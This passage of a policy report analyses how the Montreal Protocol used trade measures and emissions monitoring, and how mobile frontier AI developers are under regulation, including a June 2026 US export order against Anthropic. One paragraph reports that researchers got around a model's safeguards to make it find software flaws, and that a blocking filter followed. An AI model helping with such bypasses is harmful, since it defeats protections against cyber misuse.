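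Forty-four of the agreements had a clause that required members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. These clauses cancelled out the increase for many of the chemicals, and in some cases reversed it. They appeared to work whether or not a country could enforce them through the agreement's dispute settlement system. However, the United States, the EU or Canada belonged to 25 of the 44 agreements, and countries that accept such clauses may already take the problem more seriously. Lundberg and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of the clauses, but such differences between countries are hard to control for completely.

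The trade agreements, especially those with an ozone clause, also led countries to ratify amendments to the treaty sooner. Governments may have wanted to avoid losing the benefits of a new trade deal to the restrictions in Article 4. But the clauses did not stop countries from replacing HCFCs with HFCs, which the treaty did not yet limit, and freer trade increased this substitution.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

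By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, except for essential uses and as an ingredient in other chemicals. Old foam and equipment would keep releasing them for decades, but in shrinking amounts. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency, reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make foam, had instead risen.

Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of a long-lived gas without visiting a single factory. Stations in remote places measure how much of it is in the air. Chemists know roughly how fast it breaks down, so

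emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ average lifetime)

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, so if the air holds 5.2 million tonnes, about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have added about 65,000. Solomon and colleagues estimate that annual emissions rose by about 15,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, between the early and mid-2010s, or around 30%. Leaks from old products could not explain the increase.

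Locating the source required monitoring stations closer to the factories. Instruments at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. Researchers trace such bursts by using weather records and a computer model to follow the air backwards. In a later study of another gas measured at Gosan, one team released about 20,000 virtual particles an hour in its model and noted where they came within 40 metres of the ground, low enough to pick up emissions. Researchers then calculate which map of emissions would best reproduce the measurements.

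In 2019 a group led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) attributes about 60% of the global rise to the region. The region was also emitting more carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and more CFC-12, which the same process produces. This suggested that someone was making CFC-11 there and not just using up old stock. The most likely buyers were makers of insulating foam. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11.

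China tightened its inspections, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Two 2021 papers in *Nature* reported that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that eastern China's had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. Solomon and colleagues thought that by 2020 the extra CFC-11 had not significantly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. If the extra emissions had continued beyond 2030, the delay could have reached a decade or more.

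The trade bans did not apply to China because it was a party. The treaty relies on members to report their own failures, and a committee then looks for an "amicable solution". The parties can suspend a member's trading rights, and they agreed to suspend North Korea's after it broke its limits on HCFCs, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. They did not suspend China's. The measurements and publicity seem to have been enough, although stopping the illegal production also suited the Chinese government, whose own law banned it.

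### Emissions without a known source

Nobody has located the source of the rest of the CFC-11 increase, partly because few monitoring stations are near enough to other industrial regions. The same gap in monitoring has made it hard to trace a newer rise in emissions of HCFC-141b, which replaced CFC-11 in much of the developing world's foam. Global emissions of HCFC-141b rose from 2017 to 2021, although countries reported making less of it. Western and colleagues could monitor east Asia, north-western Europe, the United States and Australia, but these regions produced only about 30% of global emissions in 2020, and their combined emissions had probably fallen. The global increase may have come from unreported production, or from people throwing away old refrigerators, which would break no rule.

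Other emissions come from a gap in the treaty, which does not limit chemicals that factories use up as feedstock (raw material for other products), though countries must report how much they make. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, estimated that 90% of CFC-113 emissions in 2015–2019 came from its use in making a common HFC refrigerant. They also estimated that production for this purpose more than doubled between 2004 and 2019, while the amount countries reported fell. They think much of the unreported production was in low- and middle-income countries. Some of it may have been legal, because factories do not have to report CFC-113 that they make and use up in one continuous process.

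*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that the negotiators left feedstocks out because they assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. It projects that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes. Emissions at that rate could delay the recovery of the ozone layer over the middle latitudes by six to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

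## When a trade threat brings countries into an agreement

South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol partly because it feared a trade ban on electronics, but members never adopted the ban. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so it leaves little trace in trade figures. Economists have therefore studied such threats using mathematical models, laboratory experiments and treaty ratification dates. In theory, a trade threat can bring every country into an agreement, but only if trade is worth enough to them and each expects enough others to join.

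### Why countries stay out

The ozone layer is a global public good. Every country benefits from it, including those that don't help protect it, so each is tempted to free ride. Barrett and Dannenberg use a simple model of this problem. Suppose there are five identical countries. A country that does nothing keeps 5, while a country that contributes gives up the 5 but adds 2 to the welfare of every country, including its own. Each country ends up with 10 if all five contribute and 5 if none does. But whatever the others do, a country is 3 better off if it doesn't contribute.

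A treaty with no penalties achieves little here. Three countries could sustain one. Each would get 6, and if one left, the other two would also stop contributing, since two contributions are worth only 4 to each of them. A fourth member would leave, because it would still benefit from the other three's contributions and its payoff would rise from 8 to 11. With these payoffs, the stable treaty has three members no matter how many countries exist.

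Trade agreements are easier to enforce because trade takes place between pairs of countries, and each can punish the other directly. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the 2002 US tariffs on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them, which allowed the European Union to respond with its own tariffs. The EU chose politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

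A country cannot punish particular partners by cutting its own pollution less, since that would hurt everyone. It can, however, make free trade with those partners depend on their pollution cuts. In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett showed that a credible threat of trade sanctions could in principle sustain full cooperation on a global public good.

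### The tipping point

In Barrett and Dannenberg's version, countries that join the agreement contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders. The outsiders trade freely among themselves and put tariffs on the members in return. Two quantities determine what happens:

- α − β is what a country gains by not contributing. In the example above, α is 5 and β is 2, so the gain is 3.
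- b − c is what a country gains, for each trading partner, from free trade compared with tariffs on both sides.

With N countries, each has N − 1 partners. The threat can work only if

(b − c)(N − 1) > α − β

The left side is how much more a country gains from free trade with everyone than from a tariff war with everyone. If that is less than the gain from not contributing, even the last country outside the agreement would rather accept the tariffs than join. With only two countries, the case that matters most for proposals about AI, each has one trading partner, so the threat works only if b − c alone exceeds α − β.

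If the condition holds, the best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that k other countries join. A country that joins them has free trade with those k members and a tariff war with the rest. If it stays out, it has free trade with the rest and a tariff war with the k members. The two choices are equally good when

k = (N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c))

Once membership passes this tipping point, every remaining country does better by joining, but until then every country does better outside. The problem has become one of coordination, and the only stable outcomes are that all the countries join or that none does.

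Barrett and Dannenberg use five countries, a gain of 3 from not contributing, and c set to zero. If free trade is worth 3 per partner, the tipping point is 2 + 3/6 = 2.5, so a country should join if at least three of the other four do. At 1 per partner, the tipping point is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so a country should join only if all four others do. At 0.5 per partner, free trade with all four others would be worth only 2, less than the gain of 3 from not contributing, so the threat would fail completely.

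Staying out is the safer choice even when every country would be better off if all joined. The second term of the formula is always positive, so the tipping point is more than half of the other countries. Suppose a country has no idea what the others will do and expects half of them to join. It will have free trade with half its partners whichever side it picks, so the only difference is that it saves 3 by not contributing. When free trade is worth 3 per partner, a country that joins alone gets 2, compared with 17 if it stays out with the others.

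Retaliation causes much of this difficulty. Suppose outsiders promised not to respond to the members' tariffs, and a country earned 4 from trade with a partner when only it imposed tariffs, compared with 3 under free trade. The first country to join would gain 1 from each of its four partners, or 4 in total. That is more than the 3 it gives up by contributing, so it would join even if nobody followed. But such a promise would be hard to believe, because a country facing tariffs usually does better by imposing its own.

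### A minimum number of members

A treaty can reduce the risk of joining early by taking effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified it. Negotiators can set that minimum at the tipping point, where enough countries have joined that the rest will want to join too. A government can then ratify without fear of being left nearly alone in a trade war, because the treaty won't bind it until enough others have ratified.

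The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, and its membership comfortably exceeded the minimum. When it took effect in January 1989, its members were 29 countries and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of consumption (Gilligan 2004). Countries outside the agreement therefore already faced a group that dominated the market.

Minimum-participation clauses are common in environmental treaties, including those without trade measures. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain why countries that expect to be tempted to free ride may still choose to bind themselves with such a clause. In their model, the clause sustains an agreement among only some of the countries. Evidence from real treaties also favours such clauses. In *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental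 treaties, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) describe a study of 55 agreements in which those with entry thresholds and precise targets tended to attract more ratifications.

The clause can assure countries that others will join, but it doesn't penalise those that stay out. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, also needed a substantial number of ratifications to take effect, and Barrett argues that this requirement did little to change countries' behaviour. The United States refused to ratify, partly because it was concerned about leakage. Canada and Japan then worried about leakage to the United States, and agreed to ratify only in return for more generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorbed, which weakened their obligations.

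### The card game

Barrett and Dannenberg tested their model on students at two German universities. The students sat at computers in anonymous groups of five and repeatedly chose between a red card and a black card. Choosing the red card meant contributing to the public good, although the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. The students earned four euro cents per point.

After five rounds with guaranteed free trade, each group voted on whether to link trade to contributions, then played five rounds under the result. It did this four times. In half of the main sessions, which represented countries acting on their own, a single vote could put the whole group into the linked game, and everyone could still play either card. In the other half, which represented a treaty with a minimum-participation clause, linking required a number of votes equal to the tipping point, and those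 who had voted for it had to play red in all five rounds.

There were 20 groups for each combination of voting rule and trade value.

| Value of free trade per partner | Votes needed to link | Groups that linked at least once | Groups that then coordinated well | Share of players contributing in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 19 | 15 | 94% |
| 3 | 3 of 5, with commitment | 19 | Almost all | 99% |
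| 1 | 1 of 5 | 20 | Fewer than half | 72% |
| 1 | 4 of 5, with commitment | 15 | 15 | 100% |

In groups that had not linked trade to contributions, only 17% to 36% of players contributed in the last five rounds, so linking helped a good deal when it worked. Groups started linking sooner when players could act alone. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups linked at the first vote under the one-vote rule, but only eight did under the treaty rule. But failure under the one-vote rule was hard to reverse. In 15 of the 18 cases where a group failed to coordinate, it kept failing or gave up on linking, whereas groups that had put off a treaty often adopted one later.

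Requiring a majority vote did not help without a commitment to contribute. In two further sets of sessions, groups needed the same majority to link but nobody had to contribute afterwards, and they did no better than groups under the one-vote rule. The payoffs suggest why. When free trade is worth 3 and exactly three players join, an outsider gains by becoming the fourth. But each of the three has only two other members alongside them, fewer than the tipping point of 2.5, and would earn 15 by leaving compared with 12 by staying. The three therefore have to stay in until others join, even though each would earn more by leaving. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), likewise concludes that success requires a majority both to agree and to commit.

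When trade was worth little, groups earned more on average under the treaty rule than under the one-vote rule. When trade was worth more, the difference was not significant, because the delay in starting offset the better coordination. At both trade values, the treaty rule protected the worst-performing groups, which mostly lost time instead of getting stuck in the linked game without enough members.

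The experiment is a limited guide to how governments would behave, because the players were students playing for a few euros. The players were also identical, so no group contained the equivalent of India or China, which could largely do without the others' CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg chose payoffs for which the threat could work, and guaranteed free trade to any group that didn't link trade to pollution cuts. In reality, a failed attempt to link the two might damage trade for years. The model also leaves out leakage. Barrett and Dannenberg expect leakage to make a few countries less willing to cut pollution alone, but more willing to use trade measures if they did.

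### Evidence from ratification dates

If the Montreal Protocol had a tipping point, each new member should have given the remaining countries more reason to join. Two studies have tested this, with different results.

*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) compared 89 countries by whether they had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 1990. Its statistical model allowed one country's decision to affect another's, with more weight on countries that traded heavily with each other. The study found little sign that countries influenced one another. It also rejected free riding as the reason some had not ratified, a result that doesn't fit well with the simple model of a public good.

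*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses ratification dates to estimate how much governments influence each other's decisions to join. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join or wait, and the benefit of joining grows over time. If other countries' membership makes joining more attractive, governments should ratify sooner than they would in isolation. According to Bellelli and colleagues, Wagner found that this influence shortened the time to ratification by an average of 12%, or 208 days. Trade ties accounted for an 11% reduction and appeared to be the most important channel, ahead of reputation and a sense of fairness.

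Much of the disagreement probably comes from Beron and colleagues' cut-off in 1990, three years after the treaty was signed, when most of the eventual members had not yet ratified. They had to treat a country that joined in 1991, as China did, like one that stayed out until 2009. The cut-off also fell in the first year of the trade bans, so if the pressure to join grew as more countries entered, their data would miss most of it. Ratification dates preserve the order in which countries joined and show differences between them even after every country has ratified.

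One difficulty with Wagner's estimate is that countries may ratify close together because they are responding to the same news, such as the creation of the Multilateral Fund, and this is hard to separate from the influence of one country on another. The estimated effect is also modest. If 208 days is 12% of the time countries would otherwise have taken, they would have taken about four years and nine months. Evidence that countries ratified about seven months earlier does not show that any country joined that would otherwise have stayed out.

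Countries also follow one another into treaties that have no trade bans. Bellelli and colleagues estimate, from their research on 258 agreements, that the probability of ratification rises by as much as 80% if all of a country's neighbours have ratified. Imitation or diplomatic pressure could explain this. They also describe a comparison of six treaties that gives a better sign that trade restrictions matter. A country's level of imports and exports helped to predict participation in the three treaties that restricted trade, including the Montreal Protocol, but not in the other three.

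Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, used the same general approach as Wagner to model a wider set of global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Their model allows countries to differ from one another and to leave a treaty after joining. In their simulations, measures that make membership more valuable as more countries join can speed up universal participation.

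### Border charges and climate clubs

Governments have proposed two kinds of trade measure for climate change. A border charge makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide emitted in making their goods, at the same price domestic producers pay. A climate club instead penalizes imports from countries that have not joined, however much pollution each product caused.

Barrett explains that a full border charge, combined with a refund of the carbon price to exporters, would neutralise leakage through trade. Foreign producers would gain no advantage in the home market, and home producers would face no disadvantage abroad. But a country without a carbon price could still free ride, because the charge would not apply to goods it made for its own use. Officials would also have to work out the emissions from making each product. Two identical steel beams from the same country may have caused very different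 emissions, depending on where the mills got their electricity.

A penalty meant to make countries join can be cruder, because it works through its total cost to the outsider and officials don't need to measure each factory's emissions. But a larger penalty is more likely to provoke retaliation, and the members may lose more by imposing it. A general tariff would also be harder to justify under the WTO's rulings on shrimp. The United States could defend a ban on shrimp caught in a way that killed turtles, but a general tariff would fall on a country's clothes and toys because of the emissions from its power stations.

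The economist William Nordhaus made the main case for penalizing countries that stay out of a climate agreement in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a full club. A higher carbon price increases what a country saves by staying out, so the club must impose a larger penalty or accept less ambitious cuts.

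Nordhaus assumed that countries had agreed beforehand not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg regard this assumption as the critical weakness, since it removes much of the risk of joining early. Nordhaus also used a computer algorithm to find which members the club would end up with. Such a simulation can show that a full club is stable once it exists, but not whether real governments would manage to form one. Nordhaus suggested that a large conference could set up the club, much as the 1944 Bretton Woods conference designed the post-war monetary system. That would be closer to the treaty rule in the card game than to countries acting alone.

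A club could offer its members lower tariffs instead of penalising outsiders. This would provoke less opposition, but tariffs between most countries were already low when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote, so a club could not lower them much further.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour compared carbon border taxes with a climate club in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), using a model of world trade with many countries and industries. In the model, adding carbon border taxes to existing tariffs did little to reduce global emissions. A climate club achieved roughly one-third to two-thirds of the reduction that would be best for the world as a whole, depending on which countries started it. These estimates assume well-designed policies, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The results support Barrett's distinction, since they show that a measure can protect home producers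 from unfair competition without preventing most foreign pollution.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union has chosen a border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Imports since 1 January 2026 also carry a charge tied to the price of permits in the EU carbon market. Importers pay it by buying certificates, but they cannot start buying those for 2026 imports until February 2027.

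The charge will rise as the EU withdraws the free permits it gives its own producers, from a 2.5% reduction in 2026 to complete withdrawal in 2034. Suppose permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and a European mill would have received free permits for 1.4 tonnes per tonne of steel before the reduction. In 2026 it receives permits for 1.365 tonnes. An importer of a tonne of steel that caused 2 tonnes of emissions would then pay for the remaining 0.635 tonnes, or about €51. In 2034, at the same permit price, the importer would pay for the full 2 tonnes, or €160. The charge is lower on steel from cleaner mills, so it rewards foreign producers for cutting emissions even if their governments do nothing.

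The measure affects leakage much as a sale rule does, because it applies to steel sold to European customers wherever the steel is made. But it began without the refund for exporters in Barrett's version, so European steel may still lose customers in other countries to steel made without a carbon price. Foreign companies can also send steel from their cleanest mills to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, just as egg farmers could split their production under California's law.

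Other governments have objected even though the charge is milder than a club's penalty. Russia opened a WTO dispute against it in May 2025. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, condemned such measures as unilateral and discriminatory. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, threatened to retaliate, but India concluded trade negotiations with the EU in January 2026 without winning an exemption. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States that it would work on applying the charge more flexibly.

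Some countries have also moved towards pricing carbon themselves. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up a carbon market. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both had other reasons to act, and China had been planning the expansion for years. But the EU deducts any carbon price already paid in the country of origin, so a government that introduces one can collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. The deduction gives exporting countries a reason to adopt a carbon price without the EU threatening the rest of their trade. The incentive is strongest for countries like Turkey, and weak for a country that uses most of its steel at home.

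## How mobile frontier AI development is

Sceptics assume that a country that regulates frontier AI could see developers leave or could lose its lead to foreign rivals, and that a safety mandate would cost enough to cause this. An American developer would find it hard to leave, because most of the chips and much of the money it needs are in the United States, and the government could probably stop it. The United States could more plausibly lose its lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and a rule that halved the pace of American development could erase that lead in little more than a year.

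### Chips and data centres

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Both companies rent nearly all of this from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. A developer that wanted to move abroad would therefore have few chips of its own to ship and would need to rent from other providers there.

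Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

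These shares could change quickly because the stock of compute is growing so fast. OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled during 2025, so nearly four-fifths of what it was using in December was capacity added that year. A developer that put most of its new capacity abroad could have most of its compute there within a year or two, without moving any existing chips.

Most new capacity is still going to the United States. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, while worldwide spending on data centres will approach $1 trillion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Modelling in Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* suggests that returns depend more on how quickly a site starts running than on energy prices or tax breaks. American projects have been faster than most, but limited grid capacity, permit rules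 and political opposition are starting to slow them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will have about 15% of the world's compute in 2031, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%, only slightly less than now.

The Gulf states are making the largest offers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi state-backed company Humain plans more than 6, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). By comparison, all of OpenAI's computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and should eventually hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100 chips, more than the company was using worldwide at the end of 2025.

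Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projected that the first two buildings would open around the start of December 2026, and its data showed none of that capacity running yet. Reported export agreements appear to let the project's partners buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Even if each chip had the computing power of five H100s, filling the site at that rate would take about four years.

The Gulf has also become a dangerous place to build. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the UAE now plans to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some perhaps underground. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or schedule.

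### Staff, money and model weights

Staff are the hardest resource for a government to keep in the country, since it cannot easily stop people from resigning and taking jobs abroad. But a developer would need hundreds or thousands of them to move together, and their knowledge alone would probably not be enough to compete with the companies they had left.

AI developers can raise foreign money without moving abroad, so they have less reason to relocate to get it. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A developer that left the United States might also lose American investors and banks.

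A model's weights are the easiest part to move, but they are of little use without the chips to run them, and they go out of date. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since late 2024, so a developer that moved abroad with its weights but little compute would fall behind within months.

### Whether the government could stop a departure

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the president could, without asking Congress, block a company from moving abroad. It also argues that a company leaving to escape American control could not keep renting from American cloud providers, because the government could enforce its rules through them. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

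The government can use the Export Administration Regulations to stop the chips, since taking controlled goods out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. For the rest, the president could invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Courts have recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks this matters little here because tariffs are taxes and blocks on transactions are not.

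It would be nearly impossible for a frontier AI developer to leave the United States secretly, because it would need millions of AI chips and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. The developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but the US government could press chipmakers that depend on American equipment and software not to supply it. Any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also have to refuse to serve it.

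Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, reaches a similar conclusion, mainly on commercial grounds. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and some Europeans suggested that Anthropic should move to Europe. Leicht replied that no group of democracies could offer it comparable compute. Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one project, while all the EU's public supercomputers together had roughly 57,000 AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* has since put the number of Trainium2 chips at two sites built for Anthropic at 1.3 million as of January 2026, about 23 times the European total. The chips differ in power, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

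Europe's planned sites would come too late. The EU's AI "gigafactories" were not due to operate before 2028, and the most ambitious French project had only reached a preliminary agreement. Leicht adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Moving would have meant starting again with investors, on a smaller stock exchange. A company that believes the next year or two will decide the race is unlikely to accept such a delay.

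Both arguments apply only to developers leaving the United States. They do not apply to a state law, since moving from California to Texas is not an export and requires no new supply of chips. They also do not apply to a developer in Britain or France, which could move to the United States and find more compute and capital there.

### Slower ways out

A company might move a little at a time. Leicht wants American allies to host "a sizeable minority" of developers' compute and business, but rejects the idea of poaching a whole company. The allies could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds and quick permits for data centres. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a strong reaction. The Biden administration wrote a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the Trump administration has rescinded it.

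The current U.S. government has encouraged building abroad. In May 2025 President Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such project outside the United States. Redwood Research replies that selling chips differs from letting a developer leave. Chip sales earn money for American companies and the government can stop them later, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how politicians would behave. A president who disliked a safety mandate might repeal it to persuade a company to stay, instead of using emergency powers to stop it from leaving.

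A data centre in Abu Dhabi would let its user avoid a safety mandate that covers only training within the United States. If the mandate binds American companies wherever they train, OpenAI could not escape it by using the site. It would have to stop being an American company, which would mean facing the obstacles that Redwood Research describes.

New companies avoid these obstacles because they have nothing to move. Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Redwood Research accepts that people can leave with their own money, and a strict American mandate might persuade more of them to leave. But every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, so founding a company elsewhere has not yet worked as a way to reach it. New companies also need chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all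 the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American export rules can restrict where those chips go.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used its export powers against a frontier developer. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was only for trusted organisations working on cyber defence and had fewer. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either version. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

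Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

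On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order entirely on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing and a "significant" amount of compute for government research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) noted that the company had good reason to settle because a hostile government could have obstructed its plans to sell shares.

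The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. It now treated using a model over the internet as one. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia to exclude all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the department withdrew the order within weeks.

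Redwood Research's article says that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal. That part of its case had looked weak because the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the general rule on exporting model weights, issued in January 2025. The June order supports it by showing that the government can restrict a particular company's models by letter, with immediate effect and no vote in Congress.

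The order is weaker evidence that the government could stop a company from leaving, because Anthropic was not trying to leave. Anthropic complied the same day, when most of its staff, customers and rented chips were within reach of American law. A company that had already built up a large operation abroad might have been able to resist. The order also cut off the government's own citizens, which would make a similar order hard to sustain.

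Using this power may even encourage people to leave. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus thought the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China and make investors doubt that those companies were a safe investment. The order lasted 18 days, which was too short to test either prediction.

### The cost of complying and the cost of moving

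AI companies have sometimes warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might cease operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then a draft. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in several European cities. Altman had threatened to withdraw a product, which is easier than moving its development.

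In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill, SB 1047, partly by saying it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so this prediction was not tested. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. These cases show that such warnings are easy to make, as they were for European manufacturers who said carbon prices might make them cut back. They do not show how a company would react to a much stricter law.

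Comparing the yearly saving from moving with the one-off cost, as for smelters, gives a rough idea of how strict a law would have to be to drive a developer out. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion, or nearly $19,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, replacing the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $22 billion. A company that wanted a 10% return would need to save more than $2.2 billion a year to justify moving. Employing a thousand safety staff at $1 million each a year would cost less than half of that.

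In practice a cloud provider would buy the chips and rent them to the developer, possibly with a subsidy from a foreign government. As with smelters, it costs much less to put new capacity in another country than to move existing capacity there. A moderate compliance cost could therefore influence where a company builds next, even if it would never justify abandoning existing capacity.

There are few good figures for what a mandate would cost a frontier developer, but Anthropic's account of Fable 5 suggests what the costs would be. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said "carries real costs" with customers.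 It chose to do this before the June order, so it evidently thought the burden bearable.

A mandate could also require something no developer can yet do. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow gap in its safeguards, it would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry, because nobody knows how to close every gap. Such a law would easily satisfy the sceptics' second premise. Requirements to test a model, report the results and fix serious faults are much closer to what Anthropic did voluntarily.

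### How far behind the followers are

Even if no company moves, foreign rivals could take the lead. Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.

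Open-weight models are closer, having lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. But the average difference in score was 8 points, which the frontier would take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the estimated lag depends on whether a trailing model is matched to the frontier model just above or just below it. Fitting a trend line to each group avoids this problem but can hide a recent jump.

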